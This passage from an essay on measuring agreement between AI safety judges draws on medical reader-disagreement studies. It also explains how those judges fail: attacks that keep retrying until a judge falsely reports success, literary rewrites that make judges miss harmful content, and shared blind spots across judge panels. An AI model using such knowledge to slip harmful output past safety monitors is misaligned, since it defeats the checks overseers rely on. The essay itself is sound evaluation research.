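| Avoids it and stays in character | 48 | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Resists at the right point | 52 | 96.2% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 7 | 0.88 |

The third check is well validated. Kappa is 0.85, and the judge and the humans mostly found the same failures. On the second check, the humans failed six of the 48 responses and the judge failed none, so kappa is 0. The judge's PABAK on this check is still 0.75, the same as for a program that passes every response.

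This matters for the headline result, that 99% of 300 witnesses passed the second check. By the human labels, the pass rate in the sample was 87.5%. Vetticaden and colleagues reread the six disputed responses and found that the judge had followed the written rule in each case, so the humans may well have been wrong. The evidence for the judge comes from that rereading, not from the PABAK. Because the sample has no response that both the judge and the humans failed, the comparison can't show that the judge would recognize a failure.

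The study also accepted a PABAK between 0.60 and 0.69 if another chance-corrected statistic supported it, and used AC1 as that statistic. AC1 is never lower than PABAK on the same labels, so a PABAK in that range was almost certain to pass this check.

Two judges need to agree on only 85% of responses to meet a PABAK pass mark of 0.70. Any two judges that flag the same percentage of responses will pass if that percentage is 7.5% or less, even if they never flag the same response. In the MLCommons benchmark, the judge flagged three of 192 responses about violent crime. A second judge that also flagged three would have a PABAK of at least 0.94 with the first, whichever three it flagged.

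#### Percent agreement alone

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) shows how raw agreement can make a language-model pipeline look better than experts. Three experts labelled the same items, nearly always as "correct". They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, with a PABAK of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.07. The paper gives only percent agreement between the experts and the pipeline, which was 95.7%. It concludes that the pipeline's labels are comparable in quality to the experts' agreement with one another, and slightly above it overall.

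The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. If the two experts used each label at about the same rate, a raw agreement of 92.6% and a kappa of 0.07 mean that each gave roughly 4% of the items a label other than "correct", and that these were rarely the same items. The experts therefore disagree on nearly all the items in both sets, or nearly 8% of the total. A program that labelled everything "correct" would disagree with each expert only on that expert's own 4%, so it would match each of them about 96% of the time and appear to outperform them.

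A safety judge that never flags anything could win such a comparison in the same way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues use raw agreement partly to distinguish inconsistent judging from an effect of lopsided labels. Raw agreement can't do this without further information, because both would produce high raw agreement and a kappa near zero.

#### Papers that keep kappa or use F1

At least one study with rare labels still uses kappa. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026) compared language-model judges with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. It used kappa rather than the F1 score because most labels were expected to be negative. Kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On individual criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. These results separate better judges from worse ones, which would be hard to do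 with a statistic that is high for nearly every judge.

Vanbelle and colleagues point out that the F1 score is another name for positive agreement, so the choice in that study was between positive agreement and its chance-corrected version. When flags are rare, the choice makes little difference.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark, uses AC1 for the agreement between two physicians and macro F1 for the agreement between the physicians and an automated grader. For two labels, macro F1 is the average of positive and negative agreement. Because the two statistics differ, readers cannot tell whether the grader agrees with the physicians as well as the physicians agree with each other. In the 3% example, the same labels give an AC1 of 0.94 and a macro F1 of 0.48.

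## What did medicine learn from readers who disagreed?

Hospitals publish rates much like the one a safety judge reports. Urinary catheters can cause infections, for example, so hospitals audit whether the patients who get one need it. A clinician checks each patient's record against a list of valid reasons for a catheter and reports the share of patients who had none. Hospitals compare this share between departments and over time, but they rarely check whether a second clinician would pick out the same patients.

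### One checklist, three audits

In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, Çetin and Danış (2026) had three emergency physicians audit the same 117 patients at a Turkish hospital. The checklist had nine valid reasons for a catheter and a tenth item for "no valid indication", so each physician made 1,170 yes-or-no decisions. The most senior physician was the comparator. The other two matched the senior physician's decisions 91.2% and 94.0% of the time, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.71 and AC1s of 0.89 and 0.93.

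However, an audit publishes only the share of patients who had no valid reason for a catheter. The first physician would have reported 0.9%, the senior physician 8.5% and the second physician 25.6%. Their agreement on this verdict was much worse than their agreement on the separate decisions:

| Pair | Patients each found to have no valid reason | Found by both | Raw agreement | Positive agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
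|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and senior | 1 and 10 | 1 | 92% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Second and senior | 30 and 10 | 10 | 83% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| First and second | 1 and 30 | 1 | 75% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

Agreement on the 1,170 decisions was high partly because most were easy. Few patients fit any given reason, and the senior physician answered yes only 133 times. A patient counts as having no valid reason only if the physician rejects all nine reasons, so a single extra yes removes that patient from that count.

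Some AI judges combine answers in a similar way. Two models applying JailbreakRadar's three criteria, for example, could agree on most of the individual answers but still disagree on many of the resulting flags.

The physicians' lists were nested, with the first physician's one patient on the senior physician's list and all ten of the senior physician's patients on the second physician's. All of the disagreement is therefore quantity disagreement, which anyone comparing the three rates would notice. But an ordinary audit has only one auditor and one rate, and in this study the problem was hard to see from the kappas for the pooled decisions.

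Much of the spread came from one item, neurogenic bladder, a bladder problem caused by nerve damage. The first physician accepted it as a reason in 44 patients, the senior physician in six and the second physician in none. The form gave stroke as an example cause, and stroke was the most common diagnosis in the group. Çetin and Danış think the first physician treated a qualifying diagnosis as enough, while the others looked for evidence of a bladder problem. When they replaced the first physician's answers on this item with the senior physician's, that first physician's rate rose from 0.9% to 4.3%.

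The physicians also disagreed about the need for hourly urine output measurements in critically ill patients, because the form didn't say how ill a patient had to be. They had not discussed the items or practised on shared cases beforehand. Safety judges can also disagree when their instructions are vague, as they did over whether a language model should give financial advice at all.

Çetin and Danış recommend reporting AC1 alongside kappa for each item. AC1 was lowest for the two items that caused the most trouble, whereas kappa was lower for several other items that hardly any patient met. This supports using AC1, although counting the disputed patients identifies the same two items. For the published verdict, however, AC1 was 0.92 even though the two physicians agreed on only one of ten patients.

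The study had only three auditors in one hospital, so the size of the gap may not be typical. The 30-fold range between the lowest and highest rates also depends on a single patient. If the first physician had found two patients instead of one, the range would have been 15-fold.

### Agreement about what is absent

In *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, Pehrson, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how much expertise people need to label X-rays for training AI. Six clinicians marked 100 images for findings outside the lungs, such as fractures and misplaced tubes. Their average agreement was 0.87 on Randolph's kappa, which extends PABAK to more than two raters. Negative agreement was 0.97, but positive agreement, the chance that a second clinician would confirm a finding, was only 0.25.

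The published results rate each label with a verbal scale based on Randolph's kappa:

| Label | Randolph's kappa | Positive agreement | Rating in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air under the skin | 0.91 | 0.81 | Almost perfect |
| Fracture | 0.83 | 0.26 | Almost perfect |
| Raised diaphragm | 0.89 | 0.09 | Almost perfect |
| Lymph node disease | 0.92 | 0.00 | Almost perfect |
| Normal | 0.79 | 0.58 | Substantial |

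Eight labels have an "almost perfect" rating but a positive agreement of zero. Judging by the figures, the six clinicians used the label for lymph node disease about twelve times in total, each time on a different image. "Normal" has a lower rating than all eight, even though the clinicians agreed much better on when to use it.

Some of the zeros mean little. The clinicians seem to have used "other foreign object" only once, so they had no chance to agree on it. The researchers chose the images mainly for lung findings, so other findings were rare.

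Pehrson and colleagues conclude that the labels are consistent and reliable, especially for negative findings. The evidence is good for negative findings but poor for positive ones, and a program that learns from labelled images needs reliable positive labels. They acknowledge this need and the risk to patients if clinicians don't recognize findings consistently.

The clinicians labelled the images again at least three weeks later. Each clinician's agreement with their own first labels was 0.94 on PABAK, but positive agreement was only 0.38. Pehrson and colleagues also treated non-significant results from McNemar's test as a sign of consistency, but the test can't show that.

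### Mammograms and biopsies

The physician Joann Elmore has studied disagreement among readers of breast images and biopsies since the early 1990s. In a 1994 study, she and her colleagues gave ten radiologists the same 150 mammograms, 27 of them from women with breast cancer. The typical pair of radiologists agreed 78% of the time, counting near misses as partial agreement, and had a weighted kappa of 0.47.

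Ten radiologists assessed the same women. In 3% of the comparisons between two radiologists, one recommended a biopsy and the other only routine follow-up. But 25% of the women could have received such different advice depending on which of the ten they saw. The second figure is higher because ten radiologists form 45 pairs, and on average only about five of those pairs conflicted over each affected woman. Both figures can also be calculated for a panel of AI judges. Adding judges tends to increase the share of responses in dispute, even if each pair agrees as well as before.

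In a thesis from the same project, *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management*, Howard (1994) reports that individual radiologists recommended a biopsy for between 9% and 31% of the women. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, ranged from 37% to 85%, and those who caught more cancers often sent more healthy women for further tests. When the radiologists later met to review their disagreements, they concluded that they had noticed different things, described the same abnormality differently, and needed different levels of concern before acting.

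OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms* (2008) summarizes a study of 123 radiologists who read 35,895 mammograms from women with signs or symptoms of breast cancer. Sensitivity, the share of cancers a radiologist detected, ranged from 27% to 100%, and it varied substantially even among radiologists with similar false-positive rates. Some of this range is probably due to chance, because each radiologist read only about 290 mammograms on average and most were from women without cancer. The radiologists also read different women's mammograms, so the study can't show how often two of them would have disagreed about the same woman.

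#### How the mix of cases changes agreement

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists with reference diagnoses that three experts had agreed on. Each pathologist read slides from 60 biopsies. The four possible diagnoses were benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. The pathologists matched the experts on 75.3% of the 6,900 readings.

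The pathologists diagnosed DCIS in 31.7% of their readings, compared with 30.4% for the experts. These totals were close because two kinds of disagreement nearly cancelled out. Of the pathologists' 2,186 DCIS diagnoses, 422 didn't match the experts', and the pathologists gave another diagnosis in 333 readings that the experts had called DCIS.

The researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. Atypia made up 30% of the test set, but only 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. They later reweighted the results to match the mix of diagnoses among American women in their fifties, which raised overall agreement from 75.3% to 92.3%. The table shows how often the experts would confirm each diagnosis made by a pathologist:

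| Pathologist's diagnosis | Confirmed in the test set | Confirmed with the population's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 68% | 97% |
| Atypia | 74% | 38% |
| DCIS | 81% | 70% |
| Invasive cancer | 88% | 98% |
| All diagnoses | 75% | 92% |

Both columns use the same readings. Overall agreement is higher in the population because most biopsies there are benign, and pathologists usually recognize benign tissue. But having more benign biopsies also leads to more false diagnoses of atypia, which outnumber the correct ones because atypia is rare. For a woman told that she has atypia, the 38% figure for that diagnosis is more relevant than the 92% overall agreement.

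A safety judge's flags likewise become less reliable when a tester moves the judge from a validation set with many harmful responses to a test where they are rare, even if the judge's raw agreement with human labels rises.

The original figure caused an outcry among pathologists, who objected that the study seemed to suggest that nearly 25% of their diagnoses might be wrong, according to CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, a roundtable in a laboratory trade magazine. The figure came from a test with unusually many hard cases. It also depends on taking the experts' diagnosis as correct, although the three experts independently agreed on only 75% of the cases. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the experts' classifications predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. The participants also saw only one slide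 per case and, unlike at work, couldn't ask for a second opinion.

### How much agreement is enough?

Researchers often answer this question with a verbal scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

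Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing an example in their paper. They didn't derive the bands from the consequences of disagreement, so a kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" whether the raters are sorting photographs or deciding who needs surgery. The statistician Joseph Fleiss used different cutoffs, calling values below 0.40 poor and values above 0.75 excellent.

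The bands are even less meaningful for other statistics. Çetin and Danış warn that Landis and Koch didn't develop them for AC1. In the catheter audit, the same 117 pairs of verdicts from the first physician and the senior physician showed "slight" agreement about patients according to kappa and "almost perfect" agreement according to AC1.

Psychiatrists argued openly about how much agreement to demand when they revised the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook. In field trials for the fifth edition, DSM-5, two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately, and researchers measured how often their diagnoses matched. Before the results came out, Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues (2012) wrote in *DSM-5: How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?* that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous", 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal,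 and 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable.

Kraemer and colleagues argued that earlier studies had reached higher values under easier conditions. Two clinicians who watch the same interview, for example, hear the same answers. In separate interviews, the patient may mention different symptoms or may have changed in the meantime. The group also pointed out that kappas in this range are common elsewhere in medicine when a second doctor repeats an examination.

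Robert Spitzer, who had led the 1980 edition of the manual, and two colleagues objected to the proposed standard in a letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012). Psychiatric researchers had traditionally used Fleiss's standard, which rated a kappa below 0.40 as poor. The proposed standard would make some of those values acceptable.

In the field trials, 14 of 23 diagnoses had kappas of at least 0.40, six were between 0.20 and 0.39, and three were lower. Major depressive disorder, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, had a kappa of 0.28, which was acceptable by one standard and poor by the other.

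Kraemer and colleagues were right that a kappa depends on how the raters got their information. This explains why a kappa is low, but it doesn't show that the kappa is high enough for a particular use. A diagnosis that two clinicians often disagree about may be good enough for starting a conversation about treatment but not for choosing patients for a drug trial.

Their point about separate interviews also applies to AI safety tests. Two judges that label the same saved responses are like two clinicians watching one interview. If two testers each send the prompts to the model again, the responses may differ, so the testers' results for each prompt will probably agree less than the judges' labels.

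### Rules for reporting agreement

In 2011, a group led by Jan Kottner published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), which list 15 items a study should report. These include who the raters were and how much training they had, how the researchers chose the cases, what information the raters saw, and whether they worked independently. Researchers should also explain their choice of sample size and give a measure of uncertainty for each statistic.

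GRRAS notes that researchers often accept reliability coefficients of 0.60 to 0.80, but suggests at least 0.90 for important decisions about individuals. An automated judge would therefore need different levels of reliability for comparing two models' average rates in a safety report and for blocking individual responses.

Elmore's group used the guidelines to design its breast pathology test set, as Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013) describe in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*. Other researchers have followed the guidelines less fully. Vanbelle and colleagues cite a review of 49 studies of fetal heart monitoring. Most of the studies described their design adequately, but few gave confidence intervals, and some didn't explain how they had calculated agreement among more than two observers.

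#### When there is no correct answer to compare with

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical tests. A company with a new test often has only an older, imperfect test to compare it with. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) explains what the company should report. This nonbinding guidance covers tests with a positive or negative result.

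The FDA prefers a reference standard, the best available method for finding out whether a patient has the condition. If using it on everyone is impractical, the company can use it on some patients and adjust the calculations. If no reference standard exists, experts may be able to construct one, preferably before anyone collects samples for the new test. The FDA recommends reporting agreement alone only when none of these options is possible.

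In that case, the company should report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of using the words "sensitivity" and "specificity". Positive percent agreement is the share of the older test's positives that the new test also calls positive, and negative percent agreement is the same share for negatives. The FDA also asks for confidence intervals, a description of the older test and the full two-by-two table.

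Positive percent agreement, unlike positive agreement, depends on which test serves as the comparator. In the catheter audit, the second physician found all ten of the patients the senior physician found, so the second physician's positive percent agreement with the senior physician was 100%. The senior physician found only ten of the second physician's 30 patients, so the senior physician's positive percent agreement with the second was 33%. The FDA therefore asks companies to state which calculation they made. The two calculations give the same result when both readers report the same number of positives. Judges A and B do, so their positive percent agreement is 60% in both directions.

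The FDA warns that agreement "is not a measure of 'correctness'", and that overall agreement and kappa can be misleading in these studies.

Much of the guidance concerns a practice called discrepant resolution. A company compares two tests, uses a third method to recheck only the samples on which they differ, and then revises the table. The revised agreement cannot be lower than the original, because nobody rechecks the samples on which the two tests matched. A tester who rereads only the responses that two safety judges dispute will likewise miss the mistakes both judges made. The FDA describes a sounder approach in which all the disputed cases and a random sample of the others are checked, and the calculations account for this sampling.

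### Where AI judges differ from doctors

Agreement is calculated the same way for AI judges as for doctors, but checking an AI judge's consistency takes much less time. The pathologists in the 2015 study typically spent about 16 hours on their 60 cases. To test whether doctors agree with themselves, researchers also have to wait until the doctors have forgotten the cases, which meant at least three weeks for the X-rays and five months for the mammograms. According to a study cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who reread biopsies after six months repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of cases of atypia. A tester can rerun a language model on every response the same day, because the model has no access to its earlier labels unless someone supplies them.

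Doctors also have evidence that safety testers usually lack. In the 1994 mammogram study, Elmore and colleagues knew from biopsies and three years of follow-up which women had cancer. Follow-up can't show whether a response to a bomb-making request was harmful under a given definition. Experts can check whether the instructions would work, but someone still has to decide how much partial help counts as harmful.

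Agreement between AI judges may also be weaker evidence than agreement between doctors. Two judges may be versions of the same model or have learned from the same labelled examples, so they can share blind spots. Doctors' training can shape their mistakes too. AHRQ's *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms*, a summary from a US health research agency, reports that younger, more recently trained radiologists had two to four times as many false positives as older ones. But a panel of ten AI judges could be one model with ten sets of instructions, so its members may be less independent than ten radiologists.

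The largest difference from medicine is that some safety tests use inputs built to defeat a program. An automated attack can keep changing a prompt until a particular judge reports that the attack succeeded, whereas nobody alters a mammogram until a particular radiologist misreads it. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and the attack makes up to 50 attempts at each request, stopping at the first flag. If the errors are independent, the judge will report a success for 64% of requests even if the model never gives a harmful answer. A validation study on ordinary responses could measure the 2% accurately without revealing this problem.

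## What do agreement and disagreement say about which judge is right?

If two judges label a response differently, we know that one of them is wrong, even without knowing the correct label. Agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, because both may have made the same mistake. Human labels can show which judge is better, but wording that misleads a judge can also mislead a person, and people don't always agree about what counts as harm.

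### The mistakes that disagreement proves

Suppose a definition of harm gives every response one correct label. If e_A and e_B are two judges' error rates, and w is the share of responses on which both are wrong, then:

e_A + e_B = D + 2w

Each disputed response adds one mistake to the total, and each shared mistake adds two. Since w can't be negative, the error rates add up to at least D, and at least one judge has an error rate of D/2 or more. Judges A and B disagree on 80 of 1,000 responses, so they made at least 80 mistakes between them, and at least one judge made 40 or more, though the labels don't show which. That judge's error rate is at least 4%, which is significant when each judge flagged only 100 responses.

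Machine-learning researchers have used this relation to check classifiers without labels. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, showed that the disagreement between two independently trained models gives a lower bound on their error. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, note that the disagreement rate between two networks can range from zero to twice their error rate. But when the two were the same network trained twice with different random seeds, the disagreement rate was in practice very close to the error rate.

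With two labels, D estimates how often each safety judge is wrong only if each judge shares exactly half of its mistakes with the other. There is no reason to expect that from judges with different developers and definitions of harm, and unlabelled responses can't show how many mistakes they share.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that two experts who disagree can't both be perfect, but complete agreement doesn't rule out any combination of scores. An alarm for bad judges, also described in Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), uses this fact. The user sets a minimum accuracy for every label, and the method tries every possible total for the correct answers. If no total would let all the judges reach the minimum, at least one judge must have fallen short of it.

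In one example, the creators of the MT-Bench benchmark and GPT-4 each compared 25 pairs of answers, choosing the better answer or calling a tie. The creators called ten ties and GPT-4 called three. The totals alone show that they can't both have been more than 46% accurate on every label.

An alarm that uses only totals never goes off when two judges report the same rate, because the correct labels could have that total too. For judges A and B, using all four cells of the two-by-two table rules out only that both judges are more than about 96% accurate on harmful responses and also on harmless ones. If the harmful responses are exactly the 60 that both flagged, each judge catches all of them and clears 900 of the 940 harmless ones. Both would pass a demanding standard, although 40% of each judge's flags would be wrong.

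### When the reported rates are equal

Equal rates do reveal something about accuracy. Let π be the true rate, Se a judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful responses it flags) and Sp its specificity (the share of harmless responses it passes). Its reported rate is then π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp). Setting this equal for two judges gives:

π(Se_A − Se_B) = (1 − π)(Sp_A − Sp_B)

The judge with the higher sensitivity also has the higher specificity, because both judges flag the same number of responses. If one flags ten more harmful responses than the other, it must flag ten fewer harmless ones.

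A stricter judge normally catches more harm but also raises more false alarms, so it reports a higher harm rate than a more lenient judge. When two judges report the same rate, either they are equally accurate on both harmful and harmless responses, or one is more accurate on both.

A set of published results happens to show this exactly. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges on 100 responses, half of which people had labelled unsafe. Their error rates give these counts for two of the judges:

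| | HarmBench classifier | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses flagged, of 50 | 44 | 49 |
| Safe responses flagged, of 50 | 11 | 6 |
| Total flags | 55 | 55 |
| Mistakes | 17 | 7 |

Both judges' scores are 55%, but WildGuard correctly flagged five more unsafe responses and wrongly flagged five fewer safe ones. Because WildGuard made ten fewer mistakes, the judges must have disagreed on at least ten responses, and they could have disagreed on as many as 24.

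To find out which of two judges is better, a tester needs to label only the responses on which they disagree. When the judges agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those responses don't affect the comparison. Suppose experts read the 80 responses on which A and B disagree and find that 30 of the 40 flagged only by A are harmful, compared with 10 of the 40 flagged only by B. Judge A is then wrong on 20 of the 80 and judge B on 60. Because both judges flag the same number of responses, A has higher sensitivity and higher specificity, whichever of the other 920 responses are harmful.

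This ranks the judges but doesn't show how accurate either one is. A catches 90 of 100 harmful responses if the judges are right wherever they agree, but only 90 of 200 if the 860 responses that both passed include another 100 harmful ones. The FDA's warning about discrepant resolution applies to inferring accuracy from such a ranking.

### A match at only one true rate

Whether two judges report the same rate can depend on the responses they happen to label. Suppose judge E has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and judge F has 0.60 and 0.90. Judge E is clearly better, yet there is one true rate at which nobody could tell them apart by their totals:

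| True rate | E reports | F reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| 21.05% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 50% | 46% | 35% |

In the middle row, both judges also come close to the true rate. Out of 1,000 responses, each flags about 205. About 189 of E's flags are correct, but only 126 of F's. Judge F misses 84 harmful responses and wrongly flags 79 harmless ones, and these mistakes nearly cancel in the total. (Testers can correct a reported rate if they know a judge's error rates.)

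If the two judges make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 18% of these responses, so by the D/2 bound at least one of them is wrong on at least 9%. The actual error rates are 16% for F and 4% for E.

Now suppose the developer retrains the model and the true rate falls to 5%. The measured rate falls to 6.4% with judge E and 12.5% with judge F, so two testers whose results matched for the old model would now get results that differ by nearly a factor of two. On a test set with much more harm, judge F would give the lower rate.

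If a judge's error rates stay fixed, its reported rate rises in a straight line as the true rate rises. Two different lines cross at most once, so if two judges report matching rates on two test sets with very different true rates, that suggests they have the same sensitivity and specificity. A match on one test set is weaker evidence. Judges with the same sensitivity and specificity could still flag different responses. The reasoning also fails if a judge's error rates change from one test set to the next, as they often do.

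### Comparing judges with human labels

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses from the HarmBench validation set. Three people had labelled each response, and the majority called about 45% of them harmful. One judge was the HarmBench classifier. The others were small general-purpose models that Gao asked whether the response complied with the harmful request. The published figures imply these totals:

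| Judge | Responses flagged | Reported rate | Recall (sensitivity) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 53% | 0.974 | 0.835 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 36% | 0.648 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 8% | 0.174 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 3% | 0.059 | 0.889 |

Even without human labels, flag rates of 53% and 3% would be enough to prove that one judge was wrong on at least a quarter of the responses, but not which one. Checking a sample of each judge's flags would favour Qwen2.5-3B, the less accurate judge. Sixteen of its 18 flags were correct, a higher proportion than the classifier's, but it missed about 254 harmful responses, compared with the classifier's seven.

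Gao recommends using a dedicated classifier rather than a prompted model. The study only weakly supports that as a general rule, because the HarmBench team built this dataset to validate this classifier. Gao also didn't tune the prompted models' instructions, and those models have at most about 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than the ones many testers now use as judges.

#### Labels only for flagged responses

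The largest set of human labels comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They attacked four open models with 100 HarmBench requests, using five methods, and ran a version of the StrongReject judge on the results. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that the judge had flagged. They found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the flags were correct. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong counts, giving 78% as harmful.)

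The labels can't show how much harm StrongReject missed, because nobody labelled the responses it passed. Schwinn and colleagues left those out to save money, since most attacks fail and most of the passed responses are plain refusals. The 22% also doesn't apply to an ordinary test. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, generates up to 10,000 responses to a request, which gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, Best-of-N was the most successful attack by the judge's count and the least successful once the researchers accounted for false alarms.

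The title refers to four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier and LlamaGuard. On a balanced set of 2,746 of the labelled responses, half harmful and half harmless, they did little better than chance. This is partly because of how the researchers chose the responses. A judge that gave exactly the same labels as StrongReject would flag all 2,746 and be right on half, however well it did on ordinary responses. But the choice of responses doesn't explain everything. JailJudge also gives scores, and on responses from Llama-3.1-8B those scores hardly separated harmful from harmless, whatever threshold the researchers used.

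So the result is good evidence that a second judge often can't tell a first judge's correct flags from its false ones, but it gives little reason to think that safety judges do no better than chance on a whole test.

#### Responses that split a judge

A judge's inconsistency can show which labels need checking. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of stacked defences against jailbreaks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) had a language model judge each response five times and took the majority verdict. One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the verdicts. On the 341 responses where the five verdicts had split, the researcher agreed with the majority only 56% of the time, which was barely better than chance (kappa 0.01).

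Unanimous verdicts did better, but the researcher agreed with only 63 of 80 (79%). One person's labels are a weak standard, although the researcher gave the same label to 93% of the responses they reread later. Across the whole sample, which was mostly hard cases, the judge had a precision of 0.85 and a sensitivity of 0.69 against the researcher's labels.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also replaced the judge's labels with the researcher's wherever they had both. Of 2,400 attack results, 153 changed to harmful and 60 to harmless. Nearly 9% of the labels changed, but the overall success rate rose by less than four percentage points.

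### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps to find mistakes only if the new ones make different mistakes. Researchers measure this by scoring each judge against trusted labels, marking its mistakes, and correlating the marks for every pair of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly this many independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

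In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges made from five small open models, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. This figure doesn't predict how often the panel's majority vote is right, but it matters for significance tests, because ten judges' votes on 100 pairs of responses are not 1,000 independent observations. For one group of questions, 28% of simulated comparisons were significant when each vote counted as an observation but not when each pair counted once.

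More accurate judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right on 92% of pairs in a general test of answer quality, but their error correlation was 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the task was to choose the preferred response, their average accuracy was 71% and their error correlation was 0.60. The majority vote of the three was right on 68% of these pairs, so combining the judges did not improve accuracy.

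Those safety figures show that agreement between two judges can add little evidence that they are right. If each judge is right 71% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.60, they are right about 75% of the time when they agree. If their errors were independent, they would be right 86% of the time when they agreed.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't seem to solve this. In the general test, frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier models and small open models was much lower, at 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the number of effective votes on the safety pairs from 2.0 to 3.1 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%. On the general test, however, the three frontier models from different companies beat the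 mixed panel. A weaker judge's mistakes can be more independent because it makes more of them.

Larger panels have the same limit. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) had 32 models label 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, and measured their mistakes against the majority label from at least 50 people per comment. The panel was worth 1.7 effective votes on this task and about two on three tests of language inference. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the study of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, the majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, slightly below the best single judge's 0.75.

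The safety labels collected by Schwinn and colleagues show the same pattern. Judges that were right on 51% to 59% of responses overall were right on only 17% to 30% of the responses that every other judge got wrong. For some kinds of request, almost all the judges agreed on the wrong label.

Even judges that work differently can share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised kind of judge on grading tasks rather than safety tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of the specialised judge's confident errors, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The possible causes listed in the paper include similar training, a tendency to read instructions literally, and conventions that the human raters followed but never wrote down. If unwritten conventions are the main cause, some of the shared "mistakes"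 are due to faults in the instructions.

### Consistent judges that are wrong

Repeating its labels doesn't by itself make a judge more likely to be right. A program that never flags anything is perfectly repeatable, but it misses every unsafe response. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models on choosing the better of two answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so a fair judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons.

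A safety judge that reads one response at a time can't have this bias, but it can have others that are just as repeatable. Several studies have found that style affects its labels. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 responses as stories, news reports or bullet points while keeping the content. A person who labelled the stories without seeing the original labels gave the same label every time. The judges did not:

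| Judge | Original: flags | Original: unsafe missed | Stories: flags | Stories: unsafe missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 55 | 6 | 39 | 18 |
| WildGuard | 55 | 1 | 47 | 6 |
| LlamaGuard | 54 | 2 | 58 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | 30 | 25 | 17 | 35 |

The rates from three of the judges were nearly the same on the original responses. On the stories, their rates ranged from 39% to 58%, although the amount of harm had not changed. If a developer's new model answers in a more literary style, the model's reported rate could therefore fall under one judge and rise under another.

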